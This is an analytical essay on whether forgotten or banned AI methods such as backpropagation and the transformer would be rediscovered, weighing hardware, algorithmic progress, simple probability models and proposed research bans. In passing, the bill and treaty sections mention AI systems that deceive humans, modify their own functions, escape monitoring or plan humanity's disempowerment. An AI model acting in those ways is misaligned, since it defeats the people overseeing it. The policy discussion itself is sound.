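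Running a model many times also differs from having many researchers, because every copy has the same weights and tends to start in the same places. Zhao and colleagues found that feedback from a stronger model raised the average success rate of the reasoning version of Qwen from 21 to 37 percent, but Qwen still recovered only 10 of the 20 algorithms. Without feedback, its answers grew shorter, and in some attempts its output treated the required running time as a mistake. New attempts seemed more promising than further rounds of revision, probably because they can start in a different direction. If human research is similar, a hundred people with different training would be more likely to find a lost method than a hundred who all learned the field from the same teacher.

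AI systems could help search for only some kinds of lost method. All the language models in these tests were trained with backpropagation, so a world that had lost backpropagation and everything made with it would not have these models. If a government banned a method and the existing models survived, they would already contain a description of it from their training data. GPT-6 Astra's partial copy of self-distillation illustrates this. Such a model would be passing on the method rather than rediscovering it, and people would still have to get it to work.

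## How far hardware and data set the date of discovery

Barnett and colleagues argue that technologies tend to appear soon after they become possible. In machine learning, an idea usually becomes possible when there is enough computing power and data to make it useful. If slow computers caused most of the past delays, people who lost a method but kept today's machines would avoid most of the wait, but faster machines would help less if the delays came from mistaken beliefs.

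### First statement and wide use

| Method | First stated | In wide use | Machine and data in an early success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1960s in other fields, about 1971 for neural networks | After 1986 | NETtalk, 1986: a minicomputer for a few days, about 1,000 words |
| Convolutional networks | About 1980, with backpropagation in 1989 | After 2012 | LeCun, 1989: a workstation for three days, about 7,300 handwritten digits |
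| Deep networks on graphics processors | About 2004 | After 2012 | AlexNet, 2012: two gaming cards for five to six days, 1.2 million photographs |

The last row fits the claim best. Graphics processors draw the images in video games by doing thousands of simple calculations at once, and from about 2007 programmers could easily use them for other work. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, cites papers from 2004, 2006 and 2010 that put neural networks on such chips. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues used gaming cards to set records on small pictures of digits and objects. A year later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet on similar cards, won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin and converted most of the field. The cards had hardly changed in between, so AlexNet's greater impact probably owes more to Fei-Fei Li's database of photographs than to faster chips. (Hooker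 lists the 2011 networks among the ImageNet results, but Cireşan's team tested them on much smaller collections.)

Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a detector that learns to find an edge in one corner works everywhere. Kunihiko Fukushima published the design around 1980, and in 1989 LeCun's group trained such a network with backpropagation. Most of the field ignored the method until 2012, but banks were using it to read cheques in the 1990s. It caught on early where images were small and labelled examples were easy to get. This supports the claim that hardware and data determine when a method becomes useful, but Fukushima published the idea more than twenty years before most people could use it.

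### What it cost to train NETtalk

Backpropagation fits the claim less well. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) gives enough detail to estimate how long a trial took. NETtalk read seven letters at a time and predicted the sound of the middle one. Its training took 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's speech. On a VAX-11/780 minicomputer, a smaller network with 10,000 weights learned at about two letters a second.

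I assume five letters per word, including the space. For each letter, each weight requires about three multiplications, each with an addition, so the VAX performed 2 × 10,000 × 6 = 120,000 operations a second. The prices and the laptop's speed in the table are assumed round numbers.

| | VAX, 1986 | Laptop, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Letters shown (1,024 × 5 × 50) | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| Operations per letter (18,629 × 6) | 111,774 | 111,774 |
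| Total operations | 29 billion | 29 billion |
| Operations per second | 120,000 | 10 billion |
| Training time | 2.8 days | 3 seconds |
| Price of the computer | $200,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of the run, if the computer works non-stop for five years | $300 | 0.002 cents |

The estimate of 2.8 days agrees with Sejnowski and Rosenberg, who say that training took a few days. If the laptop were ten times slower, the run would still take only half a minute. The difference in speed matters most to someone who isn't sure a method works. Trying 100 versions of NETtalk would have taken nine months on a VAX and would take about five minutes on the laptop.

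But the $300 for NETtalk was not prohibitive in 1986, and Digital Equipment had introduced this VAX nine years earlier, in 1977. Earlier machines could have run simpler tests. The network that Rumelhart's group trained to detect an odd number of 1s has four hidden units and 25 weights. Showing it 45,200 examples took about 7 million operations, or a minute on the VAX, and cost about seven cents. If computing was 1,000 times as expensive in 1970, as Schmidhuber's estimate implies, the same test would have cost about $70 then, and NETtalk would have cost $300,000. Papert was right that the small experiments did not need the machines of the 1980s. A researcher in 1970 could have shown that backpropagation trains hidden units, but not that a network trained this way could learn to read English aloud.

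AlexNet did have to wait for faster hardware. Processing one photograph takes about 0.7 billion multiplications, and training went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times. By the same method of counting, training required 4.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, which would have taken the VAX about 120,000 years.

### The hardware lottery

An idea wins what Hooker calls the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors carried out instructions one at a time and fetched numbers from memory through a single channel. They handled the logical rules of symbolic AI well but were slow at multiplying large matrices, which is most of a neural network's computation. Several groups built parallel computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but Hooker says that most were better suited to logic programming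 and that there were too few customers to sustain them. Graphics chips succeeded because gamers had already paid for their development. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same with a handful of graphics chips.

Software mattered too. AI students learned LISP or Prolog, which suited symbolic AI, and Hooker says neural networks had no convenient language until Matlab in 1992.

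Hooker's oldest example is the programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837 but never built, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered its main principles about a century later, when they had electrical components that could implement them. Some of them knew of Babbage, so this is only partly a case of independent reinvention, but it shows how an idea can disappear when nobody can build it.

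Hooker overstates the problem in writing that ordinary processors made it impossible to train networks with several layers. LeCun's 1989 network had three hidden layers and ran on a workstation. Slow machines kept networks small, but the calculations for 1970 suggest that beliefs about neurons and local minima did more than hardware to delay the first demonstrations. Hooker also acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

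Today's AI chips are built for matrix multiplication, and backpropagation suits them very well. Suppose a layer has a weight matrix *W*, the columns of *X* hold its inputs for a batch of examples, and the columns of *S* hold the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's totals. Training needs three products:

- *WX*, which gives the totals on the forward pass
- *W*<sup>⊤</sup>*S*, which sends the slopes back to the previous layer
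- *SX*<sup>⊤</sup>, which gives the slopes for the weights.

A chip that is fast at running a network is therefore also fast at training it.

It is less certain whether such chips would lead newcomers to neural networks. The newest ones multiply numbers with too few digits for most engineering calculations. An engineer might ask who wanted so much rough arithmetic, just as an outsider could have asked about the tables in the Data Encryption Standard. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that research also influences hardware, because chip designers follow the methods in fashion. Chips designed for neural networks therefore leak some knowledge of them. Software would leak far more because every major machine learning library contains reverse-mode differentiation, so the thought experiment has to remove the libraries as well.

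However, graphics chips also speed up kernel methods, regression and physical simulations, so a newcomer might work on those instead of neural networks. The newcomer would also still have to think of training hidden units and using the chain rule to do it. Even researchers who already knew backpropagation took about five years to produce AlexNet after graphics chips became easy to program.

The chips would have a stronger effect later, when people compared rival ideas. Hooker cites two Google researchers who found that capsule networks, an image-recognition design, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have beaten rival designs on suitable hardware, and a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, which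 writes by repeatedly refining a whole draft instead of adding one word at a time. On today's hardware, a newcomer would get good results quickly with a neural network, but might wrongly conclude that an idea less suited to the chips was bad.

### Measuring progress in algorithms

Several recent studies try to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of bigger computers. They usually measure algorithmic improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the gain is three if the old method needs three times as much computation as the new one to reach the same loss.

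Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability is

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the computation used in training, *k* is the benefit of using more of it, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, each year. The uncertainty is enormous, from 1 (no progress at all) to 50, mainly because the value of *k* depends on just three families of four models each.

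Their formula also assumes that a better algorithm gives the same gain at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new components. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a less than 100-fold gain, even after adding other people's estimates for improvements they had not tested.

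Most of the remaining gain seems to appear only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a fairly high loss, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower loss, which takes more training. Extrapolating these results to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives the 2017 version of the transformer a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of text contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,400, well short of 22,000.

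To see how a gain can grow like this, suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to *F*<sup>−0.08</sup> with the old method and *F*<sup>−0.10</sup> with the new one. The old method then needs computation proportional to *F*<sup>1.25</sup> to match the new one at *F*, so the gain grows as *F*<sup>0.25</sup>. A method with a gain of 2 in a small run would have a gain of about 63 in a run a million times larger.

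The direction of the result is more reliable than the figure of 352, which is extrapolated over several powers of ten from tests whose largest transformer had only 29 million weights. The figure is also sensitive to the exact slope for the LSTM, which years of tuning might have improved, as they did for the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data.

Over short periods, it matters less whether methods are compared in small or large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a company whose 2026 model uses 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> with 2025 methods, a 3.3-fold gain. If the company tested both sets of methods at its 2025 scale, the gain would be 2.5-fold. The error from testing at the earlier scale becomes serious over a decade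 in which computing budgets grow many thousandfold.

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true because researchers use computers to find out which algorithms work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) uses a model in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing to the power 0.45. In this model, if the researchers stayed but lost nine tenths of their computing, progress would fall to 35 percent of its former rate. The exponents are assumptions, but it is hard to doubt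 that progress depends to some extent on computing.

### Ideas that show their value only in large runs

A method is easier to find again if its benefit shows up in a small experiment. Hinton's network with three hidden units was enough to show that backpropagation worked, though he misread the result at first. The best rule for dividing computation between model size and training text was harder to find, partly because small experiments favored a worse rule. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra computation into larger models. Two years later, a DeepMind team found that the amount of text should grow as fast as model size. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments.

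Discovering the value of scale was also expensive. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), recalled that progress around 2011 seemed limited mainly by algorithms, and that he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times as big. He credits the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with showing that a model could get better at many tasks just by growing. Hooker cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost more than $12 million. Karpathy's recollection is also evidence against the idea that researchers were simply waiting for faster machines, since at least one of them did not see hardware as the main limit in 2011.

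Cost reduces the number of people who could rediscover a method. Suppose each group that can afford the run needed to test an idea has a 2 percent chance of trying it in a given year. With 500 such groups, at least one will almost certainly try it within the year, but with only five, the chance is about 10 percent.

Researchers can spot such ideas with less compute by training models of several small sizes and comparing how fast they improve with size. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage this way without training a large model. But someone who had lost modern machine learning would first have to think of comparing these rates, which became common practice in the field only in the late 2010s. They would also have to keep going with an idea that looked mediocre, or even harmful, in its first trial.

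### Causes that grew together

Between 1986 and 2012, computers, datasets, research budgets and the number of researchers all grew. AlexNet benefited from graphics chips, ImageNet, dropout and a group that had kept working on neural networks for decades. A historian who looks at only one of these factors can make it seem to explain the date on its own.

The modern studies face the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models rose 4.1-fold a year, so gains from larger runs can look like a steady flow of new ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the opposite error. Engineers find ways to keep ever-faster chips fully occupied, but outsiders count the result only as growth in computing power. Even a sudden change can be hard to attribute. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration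 in pretraining loss*, report that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so training on more or better code could explain part of the change, as could new algorithms or larger runs.

Ho and colleagues could partly separate the causes because Meta had trained models of different sizes with the same recipe. The history of the field has no similar comparison, because researchers in the 1990s did not have the chips of 2012.

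AlexNet needed so much computation that nothing like it was possible in 1986, whatever researchers believed. But Rumelhart's group ran its small tests about fifteen years after a university could first have afforded them, so the price of computing cannot by itself explain that delay. It may have contributed, because people try more things when a trial is free than when they have to book a machine and justify spending $70.

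Hardware would now cause almost no delay for any of the three methods in the first table. A chip that sustains 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second could repeat AlexNet's training in about 75 minutes, if someone still had the photographs and their labels. The historical dates don't show how long it would take someone to think of trying these methods.

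## Would a forgotten or suppressed AI method come back?

Suppose everyone forgot backpropagation overnight, and the papers on it, the machine learning libraries and every network trained with them disappeared. Calculus, control theory, weather models and graphics processors would remain. Engineers would still run the same calculation every day, because several fields use reverse-mode differentiation under other names.

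| Field | Name for the backward pass | The single number at the end | Inputs that get a slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal control | Costate or adjoint equation | Cost of a manoeuvre | Controls at every moment |
| Weather forecasting | Adjoint model | Mismatch with observations | Millions of starting values for wind, temperature and so on |
| Aircraft design | Adjoint method | Drag | Shape of the wing at every point |
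| Oil exploration | Adjoint-state method | Mismatch with recorded echoes | Properties of the rock underground |
| Banking | Adjoint algorithmic differentiation | Value of a portfolio | Interest rates and market prices |
| Reactor physics | Importance function | Reading at a detector | Neutrons released at each position |

Weather forecasting uses a method very close to the one that trains neural networks. A forecast needs a starting state, but nobody can measure the wind and temperature everywhere, so since 1997 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has estimated that state by repeated correction. Its program guesses a state, runs the weather model forward over several hours, and adds up the squared differences from what satellites and weather stations recorded. A companion program, the adjoint model, then works backwards through the same hours to calculate how a small change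 in each starting value would affect that total. The main program adjusts the state accordingly and repeats the process. To train a neural network this way, a forecaster would have to replace the physics with an adjustable formula and change the formula's weights instead of the starting values.

Some banks and engineering firms are even closer to backpropagation, because their tools automatically generate the backward calculation from an existing program. Anyone who wrote a neural network as an ordinary program and ran such a tool on it would have backpropagation the same day.

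For backpropagation to come back, someone would still have to want the gradient of a neural network. Control engineers had the formula in the early 1960s, but it took more than twenty years to catch on in neural network research. If people still remembered that training networks with hidden units was an unsolved problem, applying the formula to them again would probably take a few years at most, since programmers no longer insist on all-or-none units and can test an idea in seconds. If neural networks had been forgotten too, specialists in adjoint methods would have no reason to look for a way to train them, and it could again take decades.

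Today's computers would also let people discover that hidden units are worth training before they had an efficient way to train them. The laptop that could train NETtalk in three seconds with backpropagation would need about five hours if it nudged one weight at a time. A student could run it overnight and have a network that reads English aloud by morning. But doubling the number of weights quadruples the work, so anyone who wanted a bigger network would soon start looking for a faster way to compute the gradient.

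### If the adjoint methods go too

Removing every method in the table would also remove much of the control theory that this scenario was meant to keep. But people could rebuild reverse-mode differentiation from the chain rule and matrix multiplication. Take a calculation with ten stages, each turning 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others. Its gradient is a row of 1,000 slopes multiplied by ten 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. Multiplying the matrices together first takes about 9 billion multiplications. Starting with the row, at the output end, takes 10 million and gives the same answer. Computer science students already learn to save work by choosing the order of matrix multiplications, so they would only have to apply this to derivatives.

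Somebody in applied mathematics would probably rediscover the method within a decade or so. People derived it about nine times between 1960 and 1987, when far fewer people wrote long programs with many inputs. The need might be less urgent than it looks, though, because some fields have substitutes. Weather centres, for instance, can estimate the starting state without an adjoint model by comparing many slightly different forecasts. And if the method were rediscovered in aircraft design, it would still have to reach people interested in neural networks.

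### The transformer and its training recipe forgotten

Losing the transformer would do less damage, because backpropagation, attention and the older networks that read text one word at a time would survive. An LSTM, one of those older networks, needs 1,000 consecutive steps to read 1,000 words, while a graphics processor can do thousands of calculations at once. Engineers who saw their chips sitting idle would look for a design that handles all the words together. Other researchers were already close to one in 2017. A year before the transformer appeared, Google researchers had published a small attention network that did not read step by step, and a month before it, Facebook researchers published a translation network that used convolutions and attention. Someone would probably find the transformer, or something close to it, within a few years.

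A method similar to the lost one might be enough to replace it. Scher and colleagues credit the transformer with two years of progress, at a threefold efficiency gain per year. This estimates how far behind the field would be without the transformer, not how long it would take to find it. If the gain is really 352-fold in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, the field would be more than five years behind. It could catch up through other improvements without ever recovering the original design.

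The training recipe would be harder to recover because it has many parts, including how to set the starting weights, when to change the step size, how to clean the text, how to divide computation between model size and data, and which answers to reward. If there are ten parts, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of being found in any year, a given part has an 83 percent chance of being found within five years. The chance of finding all ten is only 16 percent within five years and 75 percent within ten. Engineers can often manage with a part missing, so this exaggerates the wait. But someone with only half the recipe might get poor results and drop the design, especially if its advantage appeared only in large training runs.

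### A method that is banned but remembered

If a government banned the transformer, nobody would need to rediscover it, because the design is in textbooks and on millions of hard drives. The only uncertainty would be whether anyone dared to use it at scale. Rediscovery matters for methods that one group keeps secret. A ban on research is also meant to keep people from finding new methods. Scher and colleagues would let people run existing models and do smaller training runs with approved methods, but would stop them from looking for much better methods. Evidence about how quickly people first find an idea is therefore as relevant to their proposal as evidence about rediscovery.

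A simple formula shows how a ban and the knowledge that a solution exists work against each other. If *N* teams work independently, and each has a chance *p* of finding the method in a given year, the chance that at least one has found it within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*Nt*</sup>.

Nobody has measured *N* or *p* for an AI method, so the assumptions in this example are all guesses. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, which would make 10,000 teams if each has seven people. If one team in a hundred works close enough to the missing method to find it, *N* is 100. Assume also that each of these teams has a 0.1 percent chance a year of finding it, that a ban stops 95 of them, and that knowing a solution exists makes each remaining team ten times as likely to succeed.

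| Situation | *N* (assumed) | *p* (assumed) | Found within 5 years | Within 20 years | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten, research open | 100 | 0.1% | 39% | 86% | 7 years |
| Forgotten, hardly anyone looking | 5 | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 139 years |
| Secret, but legal to look for | 100 | 1% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 8 months |
| Known to exist, banned everywhere | 5 | 1% | 22% | 63% | 14 years |
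| Known to exist, banned except in one country with a fifth of the teams | 20 | 1% | 63% | 98% | 3.4 years |

When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *N* times *p*. In the fourth row, the ban cuts *N* by a factor of twenty, but knowing that a solution exists raises *p* tenfold, so the wait is only twice as long as in the first row. If that knowledge raised *p* thirtyfold, the method would return sooner than if everyone had forgotten it. The second row is closer to a ban on ideas that nobody has had yet, because nobody can be sure there is anything to find. A research ban therefore delays the discovery of an unknown method far more than the return of a known one.

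The starting guess for *p* may be too high. To match the 2.5 percent a year that Hagstrom's survey suggests for ordinary scientific ideas, each of the 100 teams would need an annual chance of only about 0.025 percent, and the time to reach an even chance in the first row would rise from 7 years to 27. The formula also treats the teams as independent, so it overestimates the chance of rediscovery if they share a mistaken belief, like the old worry about local minima.

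A count of research teams may soon need to include AI agents as well. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. If AI agents can do some of the search, a ban that disperses the researchers but leaves the models running would reduce *N* less than it seems. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models able to automate much of AI development would force governments to control what people do with existing models, which is harder than controlling training.

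### Bostrom, Grace and the argument over inevitability

The most general argument that AI is inevitable is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Future of Humanity* and other works. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* summarises it as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, as long as efforts to develop science and technology continue.

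The conjecture sets no time limit on discovery, so it doesn't show that a ban would be useless. In the formula, the chance of discovery approaches 100 percent over time for any *N* and *p* above zero, and a wait of 139 years satisfies the conjecture as well as a wait of 7. The proviso also excludes one case, a lasting halt to research. Because the conjecture is about capabilities, it would still hold if machines learned to converse by some method unrelated to the transformer, so it gives no reason to expect any particular lost method to return.

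Barnett and colleagues argue that technologies appear soon after they become possible, a claim about speed that the conjecture does not make. Their argument needs the product of *N* and *p* to be large, and to stay large when governments object. The long neglect of backpropagation counts against the first condition. The second is a political claim, and the usual evidence for it is competition between countries. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* opposes a moratorium partly because China is not slowing down. If that reasoning is right, the last row of the table is a better guide than the fourth, but it depends on how countries behave, which a treaty could change.

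Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, disputed this kind of fatalism in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace argued that people who call a slowdown impossible have rarely examined the options, and listed valuable technologies that societies have held back for years, including human cloning, geoengineering and some vaccine trials. Several countries barely pursue human genetic engineering, even though no treaty binds them and success might give them an advantage. Grace also questioned whether AI is an arms race, because a country gains nothing by being first to build something that destroys it.

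The examples show that people don't always build whatever is possible and profitable. They give less reason to expect restraint to last when a single team can break it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although scientists widely agreed that nobody should do this yet. China jailed him, and the practice did not spread. A ban on AI research might not survive its first breach if the result were a few pages of code that anyone could copy.

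Believing that a technology is inevitable can also make it more likely to be developed. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has said he is in the race towards superintelligence because he believes it would happen without him. If a hundred teams reason this way, none of them will stop, although they all might if they expected the others to.

### Proposals to restrict algorithmic research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) deals with algorithms most directly. It would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on training methods that would escape monitoring. An international body would class each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, which means it could continue under supervision. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or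 teaching prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal.

Scher and colleagues agree that governments should not make a habit of banning research, but they argue that limits on computing power would not be enough, because the computation needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. Their draft prohibits new training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and leaves runs below 10<sup>22</sup> alone. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would need fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, would take two years to train the model today but about a week by then. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the same hundredfold fall would take about two and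 a half years. The arithmetic is persuasive, but it assumes that progress would continue at the old pace after the large training runs stopped. Some of it would not, because researchers need large runs to find out which ideas work at scale.

Another objection is that a ban aimed at AI researchers would miss people in other fields. Of the roughly nine independent derivations of backpropagation, five came from people working on control, chemical processes, rounding errors and numerical software. The draft exempts most work of this kind. It would have governments stay in touch with researchers in "areas adjacent to restricted research", but in 1970 nobody would have put Linnainmaa's thesis on rounding errors in that category. Each country would also set up a secure way to report and contain inadvertent discoveries, but that would work only if the discoverers recognised what they had found, which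 Linnainmaa may not have done. Failure to recognise a method also helps a ban, because a discoverer who sees no use for it probably won't build anything with it.

Scher and colleagues argue that such a ban is enforceable because the field is small. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. Governments could also pay researchers to do something else, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet weapons scientists. But Scher and colleagues also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring the people critical to frontier development would slow the next expensive improvement much more than it would slow an idea that an outsider could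 test cheaply at home.

Some legal precedents are discouraging for attempts to suppress an AI method. American arms export rules restricted cryptography until 1996, but Diffie, Hellman and the inventors of RSA still published their work in the 1970s. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 goes further and makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, a doctrine known as "born secret". In 1979 the US government used the law against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an explanation of the hydrogen bomb. The reporter, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from interviews and unclassified material. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates free speech. A ban on publishing algorithms would raise the same question. The 1975 Asilomar conference,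 where biologists agreed among themselves to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA, is a better precedent.

### The superintelligence bill of September 2026

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar targets AI systems more than ideas. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their right to exist.

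The bill also covers systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. Reason adds the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and reports that the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system. A mathematician who published a better training rule without building anything would apparently not violate this part of the bill. The bill would reduce *N* mainly by making it illegal to test ideas on powerful models.

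Reason objects that the bill would outlaw systems people use now, since its sponsors say today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. It also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The bill's wording supports the first objection, but supporters who think those systems are already dangerous may not see outlawing them as a flaw.

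Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary but calls a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". Scher and colleagues also see a danger in acting alone. They guess that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Under the formula, if half of the 100 teams are American, stopping them only doubles the wait, from 7 years to 14 for a method that everyone has forgotten, and from 8 months to 16 for one that everyone knows to be possible.

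The sponsors answer that the bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Casar told reporters that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a fair argument for regulation, but it does not address the objection about foreign competitors, and the American pause would start before any agreement existed.

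Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI. Aguirre's wording would let developers build more capable systems only after showing an independent authority that they had adequate control. This would give companies a reason to work on safety, but it would also keep teams together and in practice, so development could restart quickly.

A law narrower than Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill may have a better chance of passing. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed Sanders's bill but that it faces long odds in a Republican Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Representative Ro Khanna had already planned a similar bill, which Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational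 extinction risk'*, describes as a ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Such laws would leave human researchers free to look for new methods but would stop AI agents from looking too.

### What a rediscovered idea lacks

Even if an idea came back, the people who found it would lack the experience of making it work. Spinardi and MacKenzie call such unwritten skill tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes them contrasting it with explicit knowledge, which people can store in a file. In The Independent, they illustrate how easily experts overlook tacit knowledge. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

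The three young physicists described in Nautilus produced a bomb design, but they did not have to cast plutonium, shape explosives or test anything. Their success is good evidence about deriving a design but little evidence about building a bomb. Christopher Ford, an arms control specialist quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back*, accepts that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons may be impossible to erase, but warns that a country could find weapons design terribly hard to relearn after a long absence.

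Training neural networks takes tacit knowledge of the same kind. Suppose someone rediscovers backpropagation and tries it on a network with 50 layers. If each layer shrinks the signal to 80 percent of its size, only about 1/70,000 of it reaches the end, and if each layer enlarges it by 20 percent, it grows about 9,000-fold. In either case the network learns badly or not at all. Scaling the random starting weights according to the number of inputs each unit has fixes this, and takes one line of code. But a rediscoverer who didn't know this might decide that backpropagation does not work in deep networks and give up.

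People can find such a fix faster in software than in bomb design. A bomb designer may wait years for a test, which other countries will probably detect, while a programmer can try twenty ways of setting the starting weights in a morning without anyone noticing. Programmers also leave much more in writing, including old code, records of failed runs and long arguments on public forums. Under a ban, much of that material would survive on private computers, and existing language models could explain a good deal of it. For small networks, relearning the missing skill would probably add weeks or months.

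The argument carries over better to the largest models. A single training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so people get few chances to learn from mistakes, and much of what they learn stays inside one company. AI agents given the full text of the self-distillation paper still fell short of its results, even on a much smaller task. If 5 percent of the people who know how to manage such runs retired or changed career each year, and nobody replaced them, 36 percent would be left after twenty years. Those who remained would be badly out of practice, and the machines would have changed. Scher and colleagues' ban on teaching prohibited research would speed up this loss by preventing a new generation from learning, which is the condition MacKenzie and Spinardi identified for uninventing a weapon.

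A halt would have to undo more than skill. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes lasting disarmament as the "unmaking" of a system of materials, competencies, institutions and meanings. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave most of the material part in place, because it keeps AI chips running under supervision so that people can continue to use existing models. They accept that a country that broke the agreement could therefore move quickly. They estimate that if the world dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.
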